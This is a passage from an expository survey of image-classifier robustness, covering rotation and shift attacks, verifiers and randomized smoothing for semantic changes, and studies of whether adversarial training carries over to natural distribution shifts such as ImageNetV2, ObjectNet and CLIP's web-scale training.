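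### Searching three parameters

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let an attacker rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its size in each direction. Three numbers describe the attack: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. These image edits also correspond to simple scene changes, because rolling a camera about its line of sight rotates the picture, and turning the camera very slightly has roughly the same effect as shifting the picture.

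The researchers compared several ways of choosing the three numbers. Grid search tries 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, or 775 versions of every picture, and succeeds if any of them fools the network. Another attack, which needs less computation, tries ten random versions and keeps the one the network handles worst. The gradient attack runs 200 steps of PGD on the three numbers instead of on the pixels. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks on MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), CIFAR10 and ImageNet.

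| | MNIST | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged pictures | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random change | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient attack | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random changes | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR10 and ImageNet, the gradient attack did no better than a single random change. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many local maxima where a gradient search gets stuck. Mądry and colleagues had not run into this problem when changing pixels. A search over only three parameters (the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts) has few ways around a local maximum.

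A shift also pushes part of the picture out of the frame, which could explain some of the errors. To check, the researchers added a black border wide enough to keep everything in view and trained new networks on the bordered pictures. Accuracy under grid search still fell to 6.6% on CIFAR10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

Adversarial training against pixel changes gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts. A CIFAR10 network trained this way scored 80.2% on unchanged pictures and 6.0% under a grid search over both. It kept 26% of its ordinary accuracy under rotations alone and 74% under shifts alone, compared with 27% and 71% for the ordinary network. On MNIST, pixel training lowered accuracy under shifts alone from 89.8% to 34.1%. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are largely independent, and found that the damage from pixel attacks and rotations roughly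 adds up when an attacker uses both.

Adversarial training did carry over to rotations and shifts, however, as long as the network trained on the kind of change it would face. New networks trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each picture reached 69.2% accuracy under grid search on CIFAR10 and 52.8% on ImageNet. Training on random rotations and shifts without picking the worst gave 58.9% and 32.9%.

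### Brightness as an extra layer

Even if the grid of tested angles is very fine, a network that is right at 30 degrees and at 30.00009 degrees could still be wrong somewhere in between. Ruling this out takes a verifier, a program that computes bounds on a network's outputs over a whole set of inputs. If the bounds show that the correct label always scores higher than the others, the network classifies every input in the set correctly.

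Many verifiers accept only norm balls. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, found a way to use them for lighting, colour and rotation. Their method, Semantify-NN, writes the change as extra layers in front of the network. For a brightness shift b, each pixel value x becomes

min(max(x + b, 0), 1) = ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(x + b − 1),

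where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Neural networks already use this operation, so the verifier can handle the new layer like any other. The picture is now fixed, and b is the only input. The ordinary pixel ball is a special case of this set-up, with one parameter for every pixel value.

Suppose the brightness shift b can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. The pixel ball that contains all the resulting pictures has a budget of 0.1, over three times the usual 8/255. For a 224-by-224 colour photograph, the ball has 150,528 dimensions. If brightness is stored in whole levels from 0 to 255, the shift can produce at most 51 different pictures, while the ball can contain up to 51 to the power of 150,528, a number with about 257,000 digits.

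The extra pictures in the pixel ball matter because a proof has to cover all of them. For example, a unit in the network might compute the difference between two neighbouring pixel values, 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. A brightness shift moves both values together, so the difference stays at 0.1. In the pixel ball, each value can change independently by up to 0.1, so the difference can be anything from −0.1 to 0.3. If the network's answer depends on the sign of that difference, a verifier using the ball can't certify the network, even though no brightness shift would change its answer.

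Mohapatra and colleagues measured how much certifiable range is lost when each lighting or colour change is converted into limits on pixel changes, either one limit for the whole picture or a separate one for each value. They compared the largest change they could certify this way with the largest they could certify using the extra layers. Lightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and hue is an angle on the colour wheel. The figures are averages for a small convolutional network on CIFAR10 and a fully connected one on German traffic signs.

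| | Lightness, CIFAR10 | Lightness, signs | Hue, CIFAR10 | Hue, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel budget | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.4° | 0.9° |
| Separate budget per value | 0.002 | 0.005 | 2.8° | 5.5° |
| Extra layers | 0.080 | 0.134 | 24° | 46° |
| Extra layers, range split up | 0.273 | 0.332 | 108° | 139° |
| Smallest failure found by grid search | 0.303 | 0.365 | 118° | 143° |

The separate budgets already give each pixel value the right range, so the 40-fold gain for lightness on CIFAR10, from 0.002 to 0.080, comes from encoding in the verifier that the values move together. Splitting the range into short pieces and certifying each one brought the proofs close to the point where failures begin. The figures somewhat overstate the networks' robustness, because the tests used one randomly chosen wrong label per picture, and a network may switch to another label at a smaller change. The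 CIFAR10 networks were also only 60 to 70% accurate on ordinary pictures.

Rotation was much harder. When a verifier of this type certifies several pictures in one pass, it also certifies every blend of them. A "1" tilted to the left and a "1" tilted to the right blend into an X, so no such verifier can certify a wide range of angles at once if the network reads the X as something else. In a single pass, the CIFAR10 convolutional network was certified over a range of 0.008 degrees. Using half-degree intervals, each split internally into 100 parts, raised this to 10.65 degrees. Grid search found failures at 30.8 degrees on average, which left a gap with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

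These tests also included an MNIST network trained to resist pixel changes. It failed at an average rotation of 46.0 degrees, while an ordinary network of the same design failed at 51.4 degrees. This agrees with the finding that such training does not help with rotation.

### Changes that have no formula

Each of these proofs covers changes that one formula can make to one photograph, using only what the photograph contains. That is enough to change brightness or hue or to rotate the image, but many changes to a scene depend on information the photograph lacks. A new shadow depends on the position of the sun and the shapes of objects outside the frame. A car that turns shows a side the camera never recorded, and snow on a road hides the markings and adds its own texture. The brightness proof therefore covers a change in exposure, but not dusk, when shadows lengthen and the colour of the light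 changes, or the shadow that disturbed Boeing's taxiing network.

One way around this is to certify a network over the output of an image generator, as Katz and colleagues did for taxiing aircraft. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, point out that such a generator needs training data for every kind of change, so they describe the change in words instead. Their method applies to models that turn both pictures and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and label a picture with the caption whose embedding is closest. They move a picture's embedding towards that of a new caption and calculate exactly where the label changes. For a photograph of a gyoza, a Japanese dumpling, the label stayed the same for 77% of the way to "triangular gyoza" and then became "samosa".

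The calculation is exact, but it applies only to embeddings. It assumes that making a real dumpling more triangular would move its embedding along the path used in the calculation, which the proof does not guarantee. A certificate for "snowy road" obtained this way would apply to the model's representation of snow and might not hold for real snowy roads.

There is a smaller gap even where a formula exists. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on a yearly contest between verifiers, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note that many of these programs implicitly assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. Rounding can therefore make a failure at the edge of the allowed set appear or disappear.

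### Guarantees from random trials

Verifiers that track every unit scale poorly to large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box. It applies many random versions of a change to the picture, runs the network on each result and returns the most common label. Engstrom and colleagues used a similar vote as a defence, but without the guarantee that smoothing provides. The vote, combined with worst-of-ten training, raised accuracy under grid search to 82% on CIFAR10 and 56% on ImageNet.

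For brightness, suppose the random shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the winning label gets 90% of the votes. If someone has already brightened the picture by a, the total shifts follow the same bell curve moved along by a. The winning label keeps its majority as long as a is smaller than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p) = 0.1 × 1.28 = 0.128,

where σ is the standard deviation, p is the winner's share and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a bell curve has a share p of its area. Since nobody can count infinitely many votes, p is an estimate from a sample, and the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. It also applies to the voting system, not to the network on its own.

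The randomized smoothing argument requires two changes in a row to equal one larger change. Brightness shifts meet this condition as long as no pixel reaches pure black or white, but rotations don't quite. Each rotation involves estimating values between the original pixels, so two turns of five degrees give a slightly different picture from one turn of ten. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) handles this by bounding the error from the estimated values. *TSS* (2020) calls a type of change "resolvable" if two in a row equal a single change of the same type, and works out a suitable kind of random noise for each resolvable type.

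Later methods cover more kinds of change, though all are still operations on a finished picture. On CIFAR10, *GSmooth* (2022) reports certified accuracy of 25.0% for the blur of an out-of-focus lens, 39.7% for rotational blur and 45.3% for pixelation. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a system gets right and provably keeps right over a stated range of change. The earlier methods in the paper's comparison could not certify accuracy for any of these three changes. *General Lipschitz* (2023) adds combinations such as a contrast change together with a shift.

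### Proofs for a moving camera

A moving camera is closer to a real scene change, and the proofs for it are recent. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) relies on an exact formula for how a flat surface, such as a traffic sign or a runway, looks from any position. As the camera turns, the value at each pixel follows a curve. The researchers sample this curve at a few angles, calculate how steeply it can rise or fall in between, and enclose it between straight lines. A verifier then checks the network on everything between those lines.

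They assume that nothing comes between the camera and the surface. The surface needs to be flat only if the camera changes position, because turning the camera on the spot doesn't reveal anything that was hidden behind something else. The method does not cover weather or lens flare.

Durand and colleagues certified 61% of MNIST pictures and 69% of CIFAR10 pictures against camera rolls of up to 5 degrees. The figures were 25% and 7% for sideways turns of the same size, and 5% and 10% for tilts up or down. Some of the networks had been trained against PGD. On MNIST, the certified share for sideways turns fell from 76% at 1 degree to 0% at 10 degrees. On traffic signs, they certified no pictures against any movement.

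They take this as evidence that the networks are vulnerable, but failing to prove a network robust is weaker evidence than finding a photograph that fools it. The region between the lines contains pictures that no camera could take, and the proof may have failed because of one of those. The verifier also ran out of time on 178 of the traffic-sign tests, about 30% if each of the 100 pictures was tested with all six movements.

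Durand and colleagues also tested a network that judges whether a runway is visible to an approaching aircraft. They certified only 16% of its test pictures for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree, both tiny for an aircraft in flight. The designers had not trained this network for robustness.

Scenes with depth are harder still. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a test with indoor objects reconstructed in three dimensions, in which the camera moves by distances such as 0.01 millimetres or turns by angles such as 0.00025 degrees. The images are 32 by 56 pixels.

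In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) allow much larger movements, but they bound the images and not a classifier's answers. They model a scene as up to 750,000 soft coloured blobs and compute the darkest and brightest value each pixel can take as the camera moves, for instance by 10 centimetres past a toy bulldozer. Because the model includes depth, it accounts for objects that hide one another. But a verifier that receives only a separate range for each pixel lacks information about which values occur together, and that information made a 40-fold difference in the lightness test on CIFAR10.

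### Adversarial examples as ordinary error

A method can work on both kinds of change even if the failures have different causes. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue for a common cause in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They argue that a network's failures under pixel attack follow from its ordinary mistakes on noisy pictures, and that these are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon".

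Add random noise to a picture by changing every pixel value independently, with a standard deviation of σ. Suppose that a flat surface in the space of images separates the pictures the network gets right from those it gets wrong, at a distance d from the original. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the surface can carry the picture across. However many pixels there are, that part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the network gets a share μ of the noisy pictures wrong, then

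d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

When the noise has σ = 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, the nearest mistake is at an L2 distance of 0.23. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, where n is the number of pixel values. This is 5.54 for a CIFAR10 picture and 38.8 for a 224-by-224 photograph, and the latter is about 167 times the distance to the nearest mistake. An attacker can cause an error with a much smaller change by moving straight toward the nearest mistake, because nearly all of the noise points in directions that don't affect the classification.

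This explains why most networks withstand very strong random noise even though nearly every picture has a tiny perturbation that fools them, a contrast described in the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020). Linear classifiers, whose boundaries are exactly flat, also withstand random noise better as the number of inputs grows.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on them. For each test picture, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance PGD found was close to the prediction. In one example, noise with σ = 0.08 caused the network to label a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula then predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When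 PGD could aim for any wrong label, it found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the boundary were flat at that distance, the same noise would produce "indri" 38% of the time, so either the network mislabels this panda very often under noise or the boundary is curved.

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that assumes nothing about the boundary's shape. If a network's error rate is μ in noise with standard deviation σ, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of a mistake. The median distance to a mistake is largest when the boundary is flat. The theorem applies only to pictures that are already noisy, so the evidence for clean pictures comes from experiments. An exception is the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues hardened, which resisted small pixel changes without getting better at handling noise. In tests by Engstrom and colleagues, a similar network became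 much worse at recognizing shifted digits.

### How far the noise argument reaches

The argument applies directly to scene changes that act like independent noise, such as the grain in a photograph taken in dim light, but not to changes that alter many pixels together. Brightening a 224-by-224 photograph by 0.1 moves it an L2 distance of 38.8, the same as typical noise with σ = 0.1. But noise raises some pixels and lowers others, so it hardly changes the average brightness. The brightened picture is therefore 388 standard deviations from the centre of the noise, measured in the direction of uniform brightening. A network could get every noisy copy right and still get the brightened picture wrong, and that picture is too far from the original to count as a small pixel perturbation. The same applies to a shadow, a turned car or a covering of snow.

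The evidence on these changes is only experimental. Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR10 networks on 15 kinds of image damage, each at five strengths. Adversarial training improved the overall score and helped most with blur, while training on noisy pictures helped most with noise. But both methods made the networks much less accurate in artificial fog and at low contrast. At the lowest contrast, the ordinary network was 85.7% accurate and the adversarially trained one 55.3%. Training on noise also lowered an ImageNet network's accuracy, from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% at reduced contrast.

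A plausible reason is that both kinds of training teach a network to ignore faint patterns, since an attacker or random noise could have produced them. Fog and low contrast make every pattern faint, including the outline of the object. If this is right, networks trained with larger pixel changes should do even worse in fog.

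## Whether pixel robustness carries over to natural images

The fog that the hardened networks did poorly on in Ford and colleagues' tests was artificial, added by a program to finished photographs. Photographs taken on a foggy day might give a different result. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examined whether networks that do well on edited pictures also do well on new, unedited ones. It tested 204 image classifiers in 213 settings, a comparison about a hundred times as large as earlier ones.

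All the networks sort pictures into ImageNet's categories. The paper counts 78 with ordinary training, 86 with some treatment meant to make them robust, such as adversarial training or training on distorted pictures, and 30 with much more training data than ImageNet provides. (These add up to 194, so ten networks are missing from the breakdown.)

### Natural and synthetic shifts

Taori and colleagues call a distribution shift natural if the test pictures are unmodified, and synthetic if someone has altered existing pictures to test robustness. Simulated fog counts as synthetic however convincing it looks, because a program adds it to a photograph taken in clear air. The usual program has no information about distance, so it cannot hide a far hill more than a near car, as real fog does. It also leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged, whereas on a real foggy day drivers switch on their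 headlights, shadows disappear, and people may photograph different things.

Fog is one of the common corruptions, which are image defects that also include noise, blur and heavy compression. The best-known test of robustness to them, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's test photographs at five strengths each. Its usual score, the mean corruption error, is a network's error rate under each corruption divided by AlexNet's, averaged over all the corruptions. A network that makes half as many mistakes as AlexNet under every corruption scores 0.5. Taori and colleagues instead used plain accuracy, averaged over a longer list of corruptions, and also ran PGD attacks.

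Their natural tests came from five collections:

- ImageNetV2 is a set of new photographs that other researchers gathered by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet's own test set. People do about equally well on both.
- ObjectNet contains the household objects at strange angles and in strange places on which older networks did so badly.
- ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 had got wrong.
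- ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust contain video frames, and each provides two tests. In one, the network labels single frames. In the other, it must also label up to 20 neighbouring frames that look much the same to people, and a single wrong answer counts as a failure.

### Accuracy beyond the trend

An accurate network tends to do better on every test, so a high score on shifted pictures does not by itself show robustness. The paper illustrates this with two models. The first gets 80% of the standard pictures right and 75% of the shifted ones, and the second gets 90% and 76%. The second scores higher on the shifted pictures, but Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust because its accuracy fell by only 5 points, compared with 14 for the second.

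Comparing the drops would not be enough either, because on some tests the drop shrinks as networks become more accurate. They therefore compare each network with ordinary networks of the same accuracy:

1. Measure the accuracy of the ordinary networks on the standard pictures and on the shifted ones.
2. Convert each accuracy p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, and fit a straight line to the results.
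3. For any network f with standard accuracy acc₁(f), use the line to predict its accuracy on the shifted pictures. This prediction is β(acc₁(f)).
4. Subtract the prediction from the accuracy that the network really achieved, acc₂(f).

The result is the effective robustness,

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Ordinary networks with standard accuracies of 80% and 90% would score roughly 68% and 82% on ImageNetV2. The first model in the example therefore has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = 7 points, and the second has 76 − 82 = −6 points.

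A treatment can raise effective robustness and still make a network worse if it lowers accuracy on both kinds of picture. Measuring relative robustness can reveal this. It is the treated network's accuracy on the shifted pictures minus the untreated network's accuracy on them. If the first model were a hardened version of the second, its relative robustness would be 75 − 76 = −1 point, and a user would be slightly better off without the hardening. A useful treatment has to score above zero on both measures.

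The trend was very tight, with standard accuracy accounting for practically all the variation among ordinary networks on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Changing a network's architecture therefore improved its accuracy on the shifted pictures by hardly any more than its standard accuracy predicted. On ImageNet-A, however, networks weaker than a ResNet-50 scored close to chance, while above that level each extra point on ImageNet brought at least eight on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues attribute this bend to the selection of the pictures from one network's mistakes, which are not necessarily hard for a better network.

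### A correlation near zero

For the networks with special treatment or extra data, Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness on ImageNetV2 with robustness to synthetic changes. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for pixel attacks, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. A network's resistance to PGD is therefore almost useless for predicting whether it does better on new photographs than its ordinary accuracy suggests.

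A few networks from the paper's full list show what lies behind these numbers. The two groups in the table each share one design.

| | ImageNet | Corruptions | Pixel attacks | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 41.6% | 21.2% | −0.77 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training with a budget of 8 levels | 47.9% | 23.9% | 47.0% | 1.35 |
| ResNeXt-101, ordinary training | 79.3% | 49.7% | 25.4% | −0.34 |
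| ResNeXt-101, training on heavily distorted pictures | 79.9% | 65.6% | – | 0.25 |
| ResNeXt-101, extra training on Instagram photographs | 82.7% | 60.8% | 30.1% | 1.59 |

Training on distorted pictures raised the ResNeXt's accuracy under corruptions by 16 points but moved it by only 0.6 points relative to the ImageNetV2 trend. Pixel attacks lowered the hardened ResNet-50's accuracy by less than a point, but its effective robustness was only 1.35. Even that figure is doubtful, because the network scored 47.9% on ImageNet, while AlexNet, the least accurate ordinary network in the list, scored 56.5%. The prediction for the hardened network therefore extends the trend line beyond the networks that define it.

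Across the whole list, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 ranges only from about −1.4 to 2.1 points. With 10,000 test pictures, chance in which pictures were selected can move a score by about half a point. The correlation is therefore near zero because there was almost no effective robustness to predict. This result is good evidence that pixel training did not help on ImageNetV2, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated in general.

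Results on the other natural tests were less uniform. The correlations for these tests come from the paper's appendix, which measures synthetic robustness slightly differently and so gives 0.25 and −0.04 for ImageNetV2.

| Natural test | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to pixel attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
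| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, neighbouring frames | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, neighbouring frames | 0.52 | 0.70 |

### Neighbouring video frames and works of art

The high correlations in the last two rows are a real exception. On neighbouring frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. Their predictions changed less from frame to frame than those of ordinary networks with the same accuracy.

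The hardened networks also recognised fewer objects to begin with. Among the ResNet-50s, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points on the first collection and −0.7 on the second. An ordinary network would therefore usually have been the better choice for labelling video, although a few hardened networks did better on YTBB-Robust.

It is not obvious why pixel training should help with video, since objects move between frames and Engstrom and colleagues found that such training gave almost no protection against shifts and rotations. The training may instead help networks tolerate compression, which leaves slightly different blemishes in each frame. On the neighbouring frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, effective robustness correlated with resistance to JPEG compression at 0.80, nearly as strongly as with resistance to pixel attacks. Training a ResNet-50 on compressed pictures also raised its accuracy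 on single YTBB-Robust frames by 6.3 points. The correlations with resistance to fog and low contrast were negative, between −0.50 and −0.64, which matches the weakness that Ford and colleagues found in hardened networks. Testing networks on uncompressed video of moving objects could show whether pixel training helps with motion or with compression.

Artistic renditions were the other exception. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other depictions of 200 ImageNet categories. One network that combined PGD training with a design for filtering noise out of its internal signals scored 22.7 points above the trend. It was also 5.7 points more accurate than its untreated counterpart, so the treatment passed both tests of usefulness. Another network, trained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial pictures, reached 57.8% accuracy on ImageNet-R, the highest of any network trained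 without extra data.

### Limits of comparing finished networks

The 204 networks differ in design, training data and many smaller choices, so a correlation across them cannot show which difference caused a result. For example, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to brightness changes and some kinds of blur correlated more strongly with robustness on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet than most synthetic measures did. But networks trained on brightened or blurred pictures gained no substantial effective robustness on those tests, so the link was probably not causal.

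Technical details can also change a correlation. The correlation for Gaussian blur and ObjectNet was −0.07 when the researchers blurred the pictures themselves and 0.40 when they used the blurred pictures in the public ImageNet-C files, which JPEG compression had also altered.

The natural tests do not control changes to the scene either. Nobody deliberately changed the scenes in ImageNetV2, so the study's best-known figures, 0.24 and −0.05, provide little evidence about new viewpoints or weather. ObjectNet is closer to a scene test, but it changes the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint together, so a failure on one of its photographs cannot be attributed to any one of these changes. By contrast, when Fremont and colleagues switched off the shadows on the simulated runway, they could attribute the difference to the shadows.

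The pixel attacks were also weak. The largest L∞ budget was 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255, and the score was an average over four attacks, two of them with L2 budgets of 0.1 and 0.5. These attacks cut an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 21.2%, but moderately hardened and very hardened networks both lose almost nothing, so their scores are hard to tell apart. Stronger attacks might have produced different correlations among the hardened networks.

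Much like Dreossi and colleagues, Taori and colleagues consider pixel attacks a security problem regardless of how the attacks relate to natural shifts, and they do not conclude that research on them should stop.

### Larger and more varied training sets

More training data was the only treatment that gave effective robustness on several natural tests, and the gains were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 categories was 2.1 points above the ImageNetV2 trend, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram photographs were about 1.5 points above it. Another network, trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection, was 0.2 points below it. The most accurate network in the study dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 points the trend predicted.

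Taori and colleagues then trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, as small as one thirty-second of the full set, or on fewer categories. Networks trained on less data were less accurate but stayed on the trend line. More pictures of the same kind evidently raise accuracy but do not otherwise help, at least up to the size of ImageNet.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, changed this part of the result. It learned to match pictures with their captions from 400 million examples on the web. It labels a photograph by choosing the caption that fits best, so it can sort pictures into ImageNet's categories without training on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that CLIP models used in this way reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven natural shifts by up to 75%.

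Part of this improvement may come from the comparison itself. An ImageNet network has trained on pictures from the same source as the standard test, so it has an advantage over CLIP on that test, which it loses on other pictures. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) points out that it is unclear what counts as familiar data for a model trained on web data, and that training on one kind of picture can improve accuracy on that kind while reducing robustness to shifts.

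Later experiments changed CLIP's training data to find the cause of its robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that adding more pictures of the same kind leaves effective robustness unchanged, so the number of pictures is not the cause. Captions alone do not explain it either, because *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that CLIP models trained on any of several web collections were robust to shifts from ImageNet, while those trained on ImageNet photographs with captions were not. The most likely explanation left is the variety of the web pictures.

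Much of CLIP's success on renditions and sketches apparently came from having trained on drawings and paintings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes a CLIP model trained only on natural photographs. Its effective robustness on renditions and sketches fell most of the way towards that of an ImageNet network, but hardly changed on natural photographs.

Web-scale training has therefore greatly reduced the natural gap, but robustness to natural shifts still does not reliably bring robustness to pixel changes. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP generally did no better than comparable standard models on its robustness tests, except on natural shifts. CLIP thus made large gains on natural photographs but no general gain elsewhere, the reverse of a hardened ResNet-50. The natural gap also has not closed everywhere.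 *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that large pretrained models did well on controlled datasets but were often of limited use on real-world ones. Spurious features caused more trouble than any other single kind of shift it tested, and more than some combinations of other shifts.

### Corruption tests after web-scale training

A corruption tests a network's ability to cope with something new only if the network has not trained on it. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C no longer meets this condition, because collections of web pictures already contain noisy, blurred and heavily compressed photographs. A good score may therefore show only that a model has trained on similar damage. In their tests of 58 models, scores on ImageNet-C had also levelled off, so the test could no longer separate the best models.

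The new test uses six distortions designed to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another reduces it to bent vertical lines. Across nine models, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points on this test, compared with about 10 on other common tests of shifted data. Nineteen people also classified the distorted pictures in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best participants. These distortions are still edits to finished photographs, so this result does not show that the models match people when the scene itself changes.

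Common corruptions can still affect large models even though scores have levelled off. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of ordinary image editing, including compression and brightness changes, and found that the models were generally not robust. They measured how far the edits moved a model's embedding of a picture. An embedding can move some way without changing the label, which may partly reconcile this finding with the levelled-off scores, but the edits also lowered accuracy in some applications.

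Corruptions may be more useful for finding vulnerable pictures than for ranking networks. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, tested 44 classifiers on ImageNet pictures that other researchers had displayed on a screen or printed and then rephotographed under many conditions. For each picture that a network had originally labelled correctly, they averaged the probability it gave the right label under 18 synthetic corruptions. Under mild rephotographing conditions, the fifth of the pictures with the lowest averages included 67% of the failures on pictures photographed from a screen and 45% of those on printed pictures. A much simpler method, choosing the pictures on which the network was originally least confident, found 58% and 36%, about nine percentage points less.

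This does not contradict the low correlations that Taori and colleagues found. A network may easily misclassify a dim or cluttered photograph after any change, whether from a synthetic corruption or a real camera, even if training it to resist one kind gives no protection against the other. The new photographs also differed from the originals only in how a camera captured them, with the same objects in the scene.

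### Hardened networks in later comparisons

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) compared 55 newer networks. Its adversarial training used an L∞ budget of 4/255, twice the largest in the tests by Taori and colleagues. Under a strong combination of attacks with that budget, the best adversarially trained network classified 62.3% of images correctly.

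The first three columns below show one design, ConvNeXt-B, after different kinds of training. The pretrained version first learned from 14 million pictures in about 21,000 categories. ResNet-101 is an older design with almost the same standard accuracy as the hardened ConvNeXt-B. Liu and colleagues report plain accuracy rather than effective robustness, but comparing the last two columns gives a rough idea of effective robustness.

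| | ConvNeXt-B, ordinary | ConvNeXt-B, pretrained | ConvNeXt-B, hardened | ResNet-101, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.8% | 85.8% | 77.1% | 77.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 73.7% | 76.0% | 64.9% | 65.7% |
| ObjectNet | 26.3% | 30.5% | 16.5% | 19.1% |
| Viewpoints chosen to cause errors | 19.9% | 24.5% | 11.5% | 13.6% |
| Artistic renditions | 51.3% | 62.0% | 56.8% | 38.7% |
| Sketches | 38.2% | 48.8% | 43.6% | 26.4% |

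Adversarial training lowered ConvNeXt-B's accuracy on ObjectNet by 9.8 points. But ResNet-101, which was not adversarially trained, scored only 2.6 points higher than the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B, so lower standard accuracy could explain most of the loss. This gap was similar for the difficult viewpoints and under one point on ImageNetV2. It was also smaller for an adversarially trained ResNet-152, which scored 13.0% on ObjectNet, compared with 13.4% for VGG19, a network with equal standard accuracy and no adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore did not help with unusual viewpoints and objects, and probably did slight harm beyond lowering standard accuracy.

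On renditions and sketches, the hardened ConvNeXt-B beat ResNet-101 by 17 to 18 points and the ordinary ConvNeXt-B by more than 5. This agrees with the earlier exception for artistic renditions. Liu and colleagues think hardened networks rely more on shape and less on texture, and that this helps when the style of a picture changes but not when the viewpoint does. That seems plausible, because a sketch of a chair keeps the chair's outline, while turning the chair changes the outline.

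They name one exception to the losses from adversarial training, the vision transformer (ViT). The average over all ten tests rose from 35.8% to 39.1% for ViT-B, the medium-sized version. But the improvement came from corruptions and changes of style. Accuracy still fell on ObjectNet, from 13.2% to 12.7%, and on the difficult viewpoints, from 13.3% to 9.4%.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is a larger comparison, with 7,200 measurements covering 1,440 ways of adapting pretrained networks to resist pixel attacks, but it tests them only on attacks and synthetic corruptions, not on natural shifts. It cites both the weak correlation that Taori and colleagues found and a later study by Laugros and colleagues (2021), in which synthetic robustness predicted natural robustness considerably better once the tests included a broad range of synthetic changes. If that result holds, the low correlations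 are partly due to which corruptions researchers chose to average.

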